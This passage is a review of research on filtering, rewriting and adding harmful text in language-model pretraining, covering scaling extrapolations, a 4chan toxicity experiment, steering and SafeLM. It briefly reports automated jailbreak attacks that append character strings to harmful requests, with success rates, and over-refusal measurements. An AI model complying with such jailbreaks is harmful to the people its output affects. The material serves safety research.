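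Both kinds of junk, shuffled pages and random strings, hurt the 15-million-parameter model. The harm shrank as models grew, and at 330 million parameters the shuffled pages began to help. After about 11 billion training tokens, every mixture with shuffled pages except the most extreme had a lower loss than the raw sample alone. The researchers expect the most extreme mixture to do the same with longer training. Random strings mostly remained harmful, though less so for larger models, but a small amount, 20% of the sample, lowered the loss slightly, perhaps because it discouraged memorisation.

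A model can learn from a shuffled page because the words are still there. When "The capital of France is Paris" is scrambled, "France" and "Paris" still occur together, and a model can learn that the two are connected. The shuffled pages also contained material the model had not seen in any other form. The same pages in their proper order would presumably have helped more, so the experiment doesn't suggest that word order is unimportant.

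A model must also avoid writing scrambled text itself. A few words are enough to show that a page is scrambled, so a large model can learn one set of predictions for scrambled pages and another for normal ones. The first token has no preceding text, and the advantage of the shuffled pages disappeared there. The researchers consider this a minor drawback because few uses of a language model depend on the first token of a document.

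### When extra text does harm

To help explain why model size matters, the researchers analyze a simple linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks, some of them useless. If the model has at least as many independent components as there are tasks, it can learn every task perfectly, and the useless ones do no harm. With fewer components, the tasks have to share limited capacity, and the error rises. Language models are far more complicated, but the small and large ones in the experiments behaved much like their linear counterparts.

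Capacity doesn't protect a model from text that is wrong. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn it, because nothing in the context marks the sentence as false. For this case, Mohri and colleagues derive a condition for when a filter helps. Suppose a model predicts the next word by a weighted vote among similar passages in its training text, and the correct word gets a share $p$ of the vote. If a filter keeps a share $a$ of the correct passages and a share $b$ of the wrong ones, the loss falls by

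$$-\log\left(p + (1-p)\,\frac{b}{a}\right)$$

This is positive only if $b$ is smaller than $a$, so the filter must keep a smaller share of the wrong passages than of the correct ones. If $p = 0.9$, a filter that keeps all the correct passages and half the wrong ones lowers the loss by 0.05 nats, while one that keeps a tenth of each leaves it unchanged. At the same $p$, a very strict filter that keeps 1% of the correct passages and 2% of the wrong ones raises the loss by 0.10 nats.

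A quality classifier doesn't necessarily meet this condition. The GPT-3 filter that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt, for example, didn't favour reliable news sites over unreliable ones.

The raw crawl would still be a poor choice if much of it were false. To check, the Stanford team searched it for pages with rare keywords from MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. For astronomy questions, an average of 2.03 pages supported the answer and 0.14 contradicted it. For world religions, the figures were 5.89 and 0. Most of the pages did neither. The check covered only four subjects, and the web is probably less reliable on some other topics than on textbook facts.

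### Extrapolating to 240 trillion tokens

The sample is about 1/360,000 of DCLM's pool, so the result might not hold for the whole pool. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between raw text and text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules, using samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each time, they looked for the crossing point, the amount of training after which the raw text gives a lower loss than the filtered text ever reaches.

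Larger samples delay the crossing. A 1-billion-parameter model reached it after about one pass through 670 million raw tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model never reached it on the largest sample. Larger models cross sooner, so the outcome for the full archive depends on model size as well as training length.

Both enter into training compute, which researchers count in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. A standard approximation is

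$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

The researchers extrapolated twice, first assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio they take from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, and then assuming four passes through the data. Both extrapolations put the crossing point for all 240 trillion tokens near $10^{30}$ FLOPs.

The two methods agree on the compute but describe very different models. By the formula, $10^{30}$ FLOPs at 600 tokens per parameter means about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes through the archive. With four passes, it means about 174 trillion parameters. A model with 1 trillion parameters that went through the archive once would need

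$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 2.4 \times 10^{14} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{27}$$

FLOPs, some 700 times less. Simply having enough compute to read the whole crawl once is therefore nowhere near enough to make filtering unnecessary.

Even that single pass would be among the largest training runs so far. Epoch AI, which tracks computing trends, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly $10^{27}$ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Many successful models use less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than $10^{26}$. A commenter there pointed out that the largest ones may have taken more.

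The threshold is about a thousand times the compute of GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take a little over four years. The Stanford paper cites a slower forecast, in which runs reach $10^{29}$ by 2030. Mohri and colleagues call $10^{30}$ "far from an outlandish amount", but they expect filtering to stay important for anyone short of compute, which currently includes every developer.

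The estimate is fragile. The sample sizes span a factor of 15, and the extrapolation covers a further factor of 24,000. Both fitted lines follow their points very closely, but each has at most five points, one per model size, and the researchers projected some of the crossing points from shorter runs. The estimate also applies only to RefinedWeb's rules, which remove 87% of the text. A milder filter might still beat the raw crawl at $10^{30}$ FLOPs.

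### How the best strictness depends on compute

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that aggressive filtering of Common Crawl made a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. Gao suggested that this happened because a quality score only approximates what developers want, so filtering too strictly by it stops helping.

Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, measured how the best strictness changes with compute. Their filter ranks pages by similarity to benchmark questions. They applied it to Nemotron-CC, kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of the tokens, and trained models of many sizes on each selection. With little compute the top 3% gave the best benchmark scores, and with more compute the looser selections overtook it one after another. They summarise the trend with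 a formula for the best percentage to keep:

$$F = 4\times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$$

With an exponent of 0.25, the best percentage grows tenfold when compute grows ten-thousandfold. The formula doesn't quite match the percentages they quote.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Best percentage, as quoted | Best percentage, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 3% | 4% |
| $10^{22}$ | 10% | 13% |
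| $10^{23}$ | 30% | 22% |

The mismatch is probably harmless. They tested only four percentages, and each row lists the one closest, in relative terms, to the formula's value. The last row matters more because its figure, for $10^{23}$ FLOPs, is a projection from models that used no more than $6 \times 10^{21}$.

If the formula held indefinitely, it would reach 100% at about $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, far below the Stanford threshold. Mizrahi and colleagues warn that the curve may bend as it nears 100%. The two studies also define "no filter" differently. Nemotron-CC has already been through language detection, deduplication and rewriting, so keeping all of it is very different from keeping the raw crawl. Together, the estimates suggest that a developer with growing compute could drop the quality classifier long before the basic rules, but both estimates are extrapolations.

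Mizrahi and colleagues trained without repeating any text, so memorisation does not explain why strict filters lost their advantage. They suggest that larger models can learn more from messy but varied text. Consistent with this, the best percentage of text to keep rose much more slowly when they trained a model of fixed size for longer.

Nait Saada and colleagues, also mostly at Apple, ran a similar experiment with ordinary quality classifiers and found "no clear trend" once they allowed for noise. They think the other team's conclusion depends on its extrapolation. The training runs listed by Nait Saada's team range from about $6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs to about $9 \times 10^{20}$, the largest being 1.3 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. The two teams may disagree less than it seems, because over that range the formula predicts a rise from only 2% to 7%, which noisy benchmark scores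 could easily hide.

Filtering still helps at the budgets researchers can afford. *TBDFiltering* (2026) used a language model's judgements to filter the Pile, C4 and FineWeb, and reported relative gains of 1% to 5% for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. Mizrahi and colleagues also trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. Adding DCLM's classifier to RefinedWeb's rules raised the MMLU score from 54.6% to 63.1%, but made almost no difference on HellaSwag or TriviaQA, a trivia test.

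### Repeating good text or admitting worse text

A developer who runs out of good text can go through it again or lower the standard. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, compared these options directly, as part of a study with more than 2,000 training runs. They scored DCLM's pages with its own quality classifier and built training mixtures from two parts, a limited set of high-scoring pages and an unlimited supply of ordinary ones. If the good set has $D_{\text{target}}$ tokens and makes up a share $h$ of a run of $D_{\text{total}}$ tokens, the model sees it

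$$r = \frac{h \times D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}}$$

times. The top 1% of pages came to 26 million tokens. At a tenth of a 30-billion-token run, the model would see them 115 times. The top 20% came to 982 million tokens, which the model would see only three times.

Including lower-ranked pages worked better than repeating the top-ranked ones. After 30 billion training tokens, the best mixture with the top 10% of pages had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%. The top 10% did better even though the test text was the set of good examples used to train DCLM's classifier, which the top 1% resembles more closely. The best cut-off also depended on the length of training, with the top 5% ahead until about 5 billion tokens and the top 10% ahead after that.

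Repetition isn't worthless, though. In the same study, which also covered scarce German text and mathematics, models could use a small collection 15 to 20 times before it stopped helping. The usual guideline of about four passes comes from experiments in which the model repeats its whole corpus. In a mixture, the ordinary pages keep supplying new text, which delays memorisation. Sedova and colleagues model the diminishing value of repeats by treating $r$ passes through the good set as equivalent to

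$$1 + r_1\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)$$

passes' worth of new text, where $r_1$ is a constant that they fit to the data. If $r_1$ were 10, four passes would be worth 3.6, twenty would be worth 9.5, and no number of passes would be worth more than 11.

At low compute budgets, however, good text repeated to match the size of a loosely filtered corpus could give better models than that corpus, according to Mohri and colleagues' summary of *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025).

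Uneven repetition does more damage, which is a problem for training on the raw crawl. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that was 90% new and drew the remaining 10% from a small pool of repeated documents. The damage was greatest between the extremes of repeating many documents a few times and repeating a handful thousands of times. Their largest model, with 344 million parameters, did worst at around 100 to 150 repeats, where it was no better than a model trained on new text with two thirds of the compute. The smallest model, a tenth of the size, lost the equivalent of 19% of its compute in its worst case, so the damage grew with model size over this range.

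Many pages appear repeatedly in the raw crawl, but Mohri's samples contain hardly any duplicates. If a page has a thousand copies among 240 trillion tokens, a sample of 670 million tokens will most likely miss all of them. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge the difference and don't expect it to change their general conclusion. It could still move the crossing point, because their version of RefinedWeb's rules doesn't remove duplicates across pages. A developer who used the whole crawl could remove the copies and keep everything else.

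### No test of toxic output

The Stanford study measures how well models predict text and answer questions, but not what they write when prompted. Its three test collections contain little abuse, and loss on such text is almost useless for judging toxicity. In DeepMind's experiments with C4, the mildest toxicity filter made toxic continuations much rarer but hardly changed the loss on clean text.

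The case against filtering is therefore about capability. A model trained on the raw crawl would also learn from the pornography, spam and abuse that developers now remove, and the experiments included no post-training that might suppress the effects. Large models seem able to keep scrambled pages separate from normal ones, but abusive text often appears in the middle of ordinary conversation, with no obvious signal beforehand.

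## A Harvard experiment that added 4chan posts

Most people use a model only after post-training, so a base model's toxicity may matter less than how easily its developer can correct it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), four Harvard researchers tested whether toxic text in pretraining makes that correction easier. They mixed posts from 4chan, an anonymous and barely moderated forum, into C4. The more posts they added, up to a fifth of the corpus, the more toxic text the base models produced. After correction, though, the models trained with some 4chan posts produced less toxic text than those trained on C4 alone.

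The researchers used the design of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4 and added 4chan posts to make up between 0% and 25% of the corpus, in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models at each level from different random starting points. Each run took under 12 hours on 16 H100 chips, so all twelve cost less than $5,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

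Because the amount of C4 stayed fixed, the 4chan posts didn't displace any other text. But the models with more posts also trained for longer, on up to 25.7 billion tokens. The study had no control model trained on the same number of harmless forum posts, so some of the effect could come from the added conversational text rather than its toxicity.

The posts hardly affected the base models' abilities. The average score on eight benchmarks was 51% or 52% at every level of 4chan data. After equal amounts of training, the models scored between 31.2% and 32.8% on MMLU. Models trained on more 4chan posts were better at recognising toxic text, which fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that toxicity filtering made models worse at recognising it.

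### Why rare concepts might overlap

As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. If toxicity has such a direction, activations from toxic text lie further along it than activations from harmless text.

A space with four dimensions has room for only four directions at right angles to one another. According to a hypothesis that Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022, a network with more concepts than dimensions lets their directions overlap. The Harvard team measured a concept's overlap by its entanglement:

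$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, scaled to length one, and the maximum is over all other concepts. The entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to every other one, and 1 if another concept lies on the same line. For $N$ concepts in $M$ dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{M(N-1)}}$$

For three concepts in a plane, this gives 0.5, which corresponds to three lines at 60 degrees to one another.

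Overlap matters because a developer who changes one concept also changes the others. Suppose the developer moves the activations $h$ a distance $\alpha$ away from the toxicity direction $v$. The position along an unrelated direction $w$ then becomes

$$(h-\alpha v)\cdot w = h\cdot w - \alpha\,(v\cdot w)$$

The unrelated concept shifts a tenth as much as toxicity does when the overlap $v \cdot w$ is 0.1, and four-fifths as much when it is 0.8.

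To see whether rare concepts overlap more, the researchers trained tiny networks with four dimensions. The training data came from three generators, each cycling through the same four symbols in its own order. A sequence could start at any symbol, so there were 12 different sequences, each counted as a concept. For 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, the lower bound is 0.43.

The researchers then varied the amount of data from one generator and trained ten networks for each amount. Concepts from the other two generators had an average entanglement of about 0.8, far above the bound. Concepts from the varied generator started with higher entanglement, which dropped sharply as the researchers added data and approached that of the other concepts.

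This shows that scarcity can cause overlap in a very small network. C4 contains little toxic text, so the researchers reasoned that toxicity might overlap with common, unrelated concepts in a model trained on it. They couldn't calculate the lower bound for the Olmo models, because nobody knows how many concepts a real language model represents.

### Reading toxicity from activations

As indirect evidence, the researchers tested how well simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the Olmo models' activations. Each model has 384 attention heads, components that gather information from earlier tokens. For every head, the researchers trained a linear classifier on texts from ToxiGen, a machine-written collection of harmless and hateful statements about minority groups. Human raters had labeled the texts for toxicity. The researchers used 8,960 texts and held back a fifth for testing.

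The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model with 25% 4chan posts than for the C4-only model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The gain was small, but the number of highly accurate heads also grew, and the later correction relied on those heads. The result doesn't establish the proposed mechanism, because a classifier can detect a concept accurately even if the concept's direction overlaps with those of other concepts.

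The researchers also listed the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the C4-only model and 11 for the model also trained on 4chan posts. This is weak evidence, because both lists consist mostly of word fragments and unrelated words.

### Steering and other corrections

Steering changes a model's activations while it generates text, without altering its parameters. The researchers selected the 30 heads best for detecting toxicity and shifted their activations in the non-toxic direction. At all three steering strengths they tried, toxicity was lowest in the models trained on about 10% 4chan posts. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the level of the C4-only models.

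They tried three other corrections: a prompt telling the model to be respectful and avoid toxic content, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

The researchers tested the models on 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives toxicity scores from Perspective on a scale from 0 to 100. These scores aren't comparable with the chances of a toxic continuation in earlier studies. The table also gives the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much each correction damaged the model. Each pair lists the figure for C4 alone first, then the figure for 10% 4chan posts.

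| Correction | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
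| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

With every correction, the model trained on 4chan posts was less toxic than the C4-only model. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxic output on ToxiGen but raised the loss by 0.61, which means the model typically gave each correct token little more than half as much probability as before.

Medium and strong steering raised the loss more in the 4chan model than in the C4-only model. We would expect the opposite if the 4chan model's toxicity direction overlapped less with other concepts. But the same steering setting may move the two models' activations by different distances, so comparing results at a similar loss is fairer.

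The 4chan model scored 8.2 on ToxiGen with a loss of 2.85, while the C4-only model scored 19.8 with a loss of 2.88. This advantage disappeared on RealToxicityPrompts, where the 4chan model scored 14.3 and the C4-only model scored 13.3. This may be because the classifiers were trained to recognize toxicity using ToxiGen texts, which would make steering work best on similar prompts.

The paper also compares steering with two methods from another team that mark toxicity in the pretraining text. One labels each piece of text with a score and the other with a description such as "non-toxic". The developer later prompts the model with the harmless label. The two methods scored 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen and about 28 and 30 on RealToxicityPrompts, with losses of 2.71 and 2.73. Weak steering of the 4chan model did better on all three measures.

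The DPO result is the most relevant to developers because many of them use DPO. With 10% 4chan posts, DPO reduced the RealToxicityPrompts score to 13.0, less than half the C4-only model's score after the same training, with almost the same loss. The posts helped supervised fine-tuning much less. The best share for DPO was 10% on one test and 15% on the other, so the optimum is only approximate.

The researchers also tested the models against an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request to make the model comply. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the C4-only model and 82% for the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered the rates to 46% and 38.5%. The steered models differ by only 15 requests, which could be chance, and strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's predictions more than the other settings did.

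### The forum and the "clean" corpus

The paper treats 4chan as almost completely toxic and C4 as almost completely clean. The 4chan posts came from a collection that Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) describe in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, which contains 134.5 million posts written on the "Politically Incorrect" board between June 2016 and November 2019. Racism and misogyny are common there, but Perspective scored only 37% of the posts above 0.5 for toxicity. Some of the rest may contain coded hatred that Perspective misses, while others are ordinary remarks about elections and world events. The actual share of toxic text in the training data was therefore probably well below 10%. The posts also include little of the abuse typical of other forums, languages or periods.

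C4 also contains some toxic text. GPT-4o labelled 2.1% of its pages toxic in the Microsoft study by Mendu and colleagues, and Gizmodo reports that C4 includes a little text from 4chan and from Stormfront, a white supremacist site. Estimates of toxicity depend heavily on the detector. Across the corpora that *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) examined, an automatic classifier found toxic language in 1% to 16.5% of documents, while a list-based method found it in 0.01% to 16.6%.

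The 4chan posts may also have been unusually helpful because they restored vocabulary that C4's blocklist had kept out. A corpus built without such a list might gain less from them, but the researchers didn't test one.

### Would a larger model need the extra posts?

The 10% share would be impractical in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens because it would require 1.5 trillion tokens of 4chan text, about 270 times as much as the researchers used in their most extreme mixture. But if the number of toxic examples matters more than their share, a large corpus may already contain enough.

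*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied how models represent facts such as the capitals of countries. In an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters, a simple linear representation of a type of fact consistently appeared once the paired names had occurred together about 1,000 times on average, regardless of when in pretraining this happened. The 1-billion-parameter version needed about 4,000 occurrences. These thresholds don't transfer directly to toxicity, which is a much vaguer concept than a capital city, but they suggest that a model can form a clear linear representation of a concept that is rare as a share of the corpus.

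The 10% mixture contained roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan posts. GPT-4o labelled 3.9% of pages in FineWeb toxic, or nearly 600 billion tokens if those pages are of average length. A model trained on all of FineWeb would therefore be trained on far more toxic text than the Harvard models were, even if no one deliberately added any.

A larger model trained on an ordinary corpus does seem to develop related directions early. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues searched saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 for directions that made it behave in an "evil" way, meaning it tried to harm or manipulate people. They could extract one within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and its effect levelled off by about 12 billion tokens. Directions extracted early in pretraining still worked on the fully post-trained model.

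These experiments pushed the model towards bad behaviour, whereas a developer wants to push it away, and they didn't include a version with extra toxic text. Such text might still make the direction cleaner, but the results weaken the case that a large model needs it to form a usable direction. They also match the Harvard results on the two kinds of training. DPO suppressed the evil trait most, while fine-tuning on example answers didn't reduce it.

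### Evidence from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment with a larger model or another forum. The closest support comes from *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). It found that training only on safe text produced the least safe base models in its comparison, though the alternative was mainly rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals, not raw abuse. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar benefit from text in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and choose well. That result lends little support to adding examples of bad behaviour, and the paper suggests that developers may need to filter out especially harmful examples of AI behaviour.

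Rathi and Radford (2026) report a contrary result in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical tokens from the pretraining text of models with 1.8 billion parameters, then trained the models to refuse health questions but answer other requests. The filtered models refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. So a model doesn't always need to know a subject to learn to refuse questions about it.

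When Rathi and Radford deleted whole medical documents instead, the models refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

The researchers who filtered out medical text argue that their result is compatible with Harvard's. A model trained without medical words can recognise a health question because its words are unfamiliar. Toxic remarks often consist of ordinary words, so a model has to learn which combinations are abusive. Consistent with this, simple classifiers could use the filtered models' activations to distinguish medical from other text, but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious diseases. If the explanation is right, exposure during training should help most with harms that depend on context, such as insults and veiled threats, and least with specialised knowledge.

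Another limit of the Harvard study is its reliance on steering. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the AxBench comparison found steering much less effective than simple prompting or fine-tuning. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu with a separate input for signals that control its output, and could steer it more strongly than they could steer comparable open models with prompts or changes to activations. Developers may therefore have other ways to make a model easier to correct. The Harvard team's DPO results partly answer the concern about steering, but they come from a 1-billion-parameter model and general-purpose training data. Commercial assistants go through much more extensive post-training, including practice in refusing harmful requests.

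### Whether developers add toxic text

No developer seems to have said publicly that it adds toxic text to make a model easier to correct later. According to Rathi and Radford, most leading laboratories apply basic filters to their training data as part of their safety work. These filters still miss some toxic text, so a developer is more likely to choose a looser filter than to add 4chan posts.

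For a company that keeps its model on its own servers, a less toxic assistant may be worth a more toxic base model. This is riskier for a company that publishes its model's parameters, because anyone who runs the model can turn steering off. Earlier studies that inspired the Harvard experiment found that post-training tends to bypass a model's ability to write toxic text without removing it, and that even harmless fine-tuning can bring the behaviour back. The Harvard team took this as a reason to give models a clearer concept of toxicity. But without steering, their 10% model scored 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 31.2 for the C4-only model, so users who turned steering off could end up with a more toxic model than if the developer had never added the posts.

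## SafeLM and rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Adding 4chan posts made a model easier to correct but made the uncorrected base model more toxic. A developer might avoid that trade-off by rewriting harmful pages to treat the same subjects differently. Maini, Goyal and colleagues tried this in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) with SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They started from the training mixture of SmolLM2, a family of small open models from Hugging Face. The mixture consists of FineWeb-Edu pages, programming questions, mathematics and machine-written textbooks.

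### Scoring pages for harm

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, first scored a sample of FineWeb pages from 0 to 5, with instructions to give each page the highest score that applied.

| Score | Typical content |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for children |
| 1 | Mild swearing, a mention of alcohol |
| 2 | Minor insults, casual financial or medical advice, a brief mention of politics or religion |
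| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, moderate violence |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, advice that could lead to harm |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for crimes |

The scale is strict, and a corpus of pages scoring 0 leaves out a lot of ordinary writing about politics, money and health.

To score the whole corpus, the researchers used two cheaper classifiers, a 7-billion-parameter language model and a small model fine-tuned on the scored examples. They gave each page the higher of the two scores, which catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones. Other models they tried were worse. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses because of "potential radiation exposure", and a smaller model flagged "illegal activity" in a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets.

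### The four treatments

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite the pages that scored 1 to 3, even though it had been poor at judging pages. It turned them into lessons for middle school students, in styles such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a talk between parent and child. The researchers instructed it to keep every idea, explain why the sensitive ones are sensitive, and make each sentence harmless even out of context. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens.

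In one example, a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains racism. The opening of the new version leaves out the place and date and adds trees that the original doesn't mention.

Pages scoring 4 or 5 became short dialogues. One speaker asks for something harmful, and the other declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. For the third treatment, Llama turned these dialogues into articles that teach the same moral lesson in the style of an educational website.

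The fourth treatment keeps the original wording but adds a tag, a token that means "potentially unsafe content", at random positions in harmful passages. The tags amount to 5% of the passages' length. The researchers never put the tag in safe text, so the model learns to predict it only around harmful text. When the model writes, a search method called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations and checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next. It drops the half where the tag is most probable and continues with the most likely of the others.

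### Attack success after fine-tuning on mathematics

All the models then received the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and immediately afterwards they all refused most such requests. The researchers next fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, to see whether the safety training would hold. The attack success rates below come from tests run after this fine-tuning.

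| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | not reported |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| The same, plus tags and SafeBeam | about 8% | not reported |

The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but that treatment lowered the rate by only 5 points, compared with 10 for rewriting and 8.5 for refusals. The researchers added the treatments one after another and didn't test each alone, so moral education might have lowered the rate more if it had come first.

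The result in the last row reflects a change in how the model generates text as well as in its training data. Tagging during pretraining still made a difference. When the researchers introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 30%.

### Why the safest text alone did worse

Maini and colleagues think that a model pretrained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The model trained only on pages scoring 0 was first exposed to harmful requests in post-training, so it had to learn from relatively few examples what is harmful and how to respond. Training on mathematics could then easily disturb what it had learned. Post-training can build on what a model has already learned from text about fraud or violence. The Harvard researchers gave a similar reason for adding 4chan posts.

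In a follow-up with the same kinds of text, Sam and colleagues found some evidence for this in the models' activations. A simple classifier separated safe from harmful text more accurately in models that had received the treatments from the start of pretraining, especially with tags.

The 5-point gap between raw and safe-only text is less certain than the benefit of the treatments. Maini and colleagues report no repeated pretraining runs, and the follow-up compared safe-only text with treated text but not with raw text. The strict scale may also have contributed to the gap, because filtering by it leaves the model with little text about politics or medicine, as well as little abusive text. The finding also applies only to refusing requests. Removing specialist knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, is meant instead to leave the model unable to explain it.

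### What the ablation can't separate

No model in the comparison trained on raw text plus refusals, so the experiment can't show whether removing or rewriting the harmful pages mattered once the model had thousands of examples of declining requests. The safety tests measure that same behavior. Llama 3.1 8B had also gone through safety training before it wrote these texts, so SafeLM may partly have been copying Llama's behavior.

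Other models also did most of the evaluation. GPT-4o-mini produced the reference scores for the pages, and an automatic classifier labelled each attack as a success or failure. Under the classifier's instructions, vague answers and answers that only discuss the harmful behaviour do not count as successful attacks. A model trained on moral lessons may well respond with such a discussion. This is usually better than complying, but human raters would measure more reliably how safe those answers are.

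The benchmark scores give little support to the argument that rewriting preserves knowledge. Training only on safe pages lowered the average score by just 0.1 points, although Maini and colleagues warn that it risks a significant loss of facts. On TriviaQA, the model trained on safe pages alone scored 34.6%, and adding the rewritten pages lowered that to 33.0%. The benchmarks contain few questions about atrocities, drugs or extremism, so a loss in those subjects could have gone unnoticed.

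### Over-refusal and when to start

A safer model can also become less useful by refusing harmless requests. *Safety Pretraining* reports "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in its introduction, but its results section shows no such effect. The test for over-refusal used 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

Results from the follow-up may explain the disagreement. With ordinary sampling, models that received the treatments early complied slightly more often with everyday requests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, though their answers were more helpful. The extra refusals may therefore come from the search method rather than the training text.

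Sam and colleagues mainly studied when the treatments should begin. They trained models on safe text first and introduced the treatments at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. With ordinary sampling, the base models were safest when the treatments began at 20% or 60%, and after fine-tuning on mathematics the best starting point was about 20%. With SafeBeam, starting immediately worked best, probably because the model needs many examples to connect the tag reliably with harm. A later start also means less treated text, but safety didn't rise steadily with the amount, so timing itself seems to matter.

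### Rewriting only the toxic words

SafeLM's rewriting changes the whole form of a page, whereas the method in *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to change only what is toxic. The researchers asked a language model to rewrite hateful statements while keeping their meaning, and fine-tuned a second, smaller model on the original statements. As the first model generates each word, the method lowers the scores of words to which the second model gives a much higher probability than the first does. It produces several versions and picks the one that best combines low toxicity with similarity to the original.

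The researchers then fine-tuned four existing models on the rewritten statements and measured the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. It fell from 0.59 to 0.16 for LLaMA2-7B, from 0.59 to 0.13 for Falcon-7B, and from 0.54 to 0.18 for GPT2-XL. The abstract gives GPT2-XL's starting point as 0.42, but that is the result of the best competing methods.

The instruction to rewrite had little effect by itself, reducing GPT2-XL's rate only to 0.48. Lowering the scores of toxic words brought it to 0.26.

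The models' output also got worse. Text from LLaMA2-7B became less varied, and its perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss, so the loss on the model's own output rose by about 0.9 nats. The study doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained on the rewritten text from the start, because all four models had already been pretrained on ordinary web text. The same classifier, Detoxify, helped choose the rewrites and scored the final models.

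### IF-Guide and the tokens behind toxic output

Both methods begin by looking for text that seems harmful. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, started from toxic output and worked back to the training text that made it more likely. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one piece of training text counted for slightly more. Leaving out some details, the score for a training token is

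$$S = (g_{\text{toxic}} - g_{\text{safe}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \log p$$

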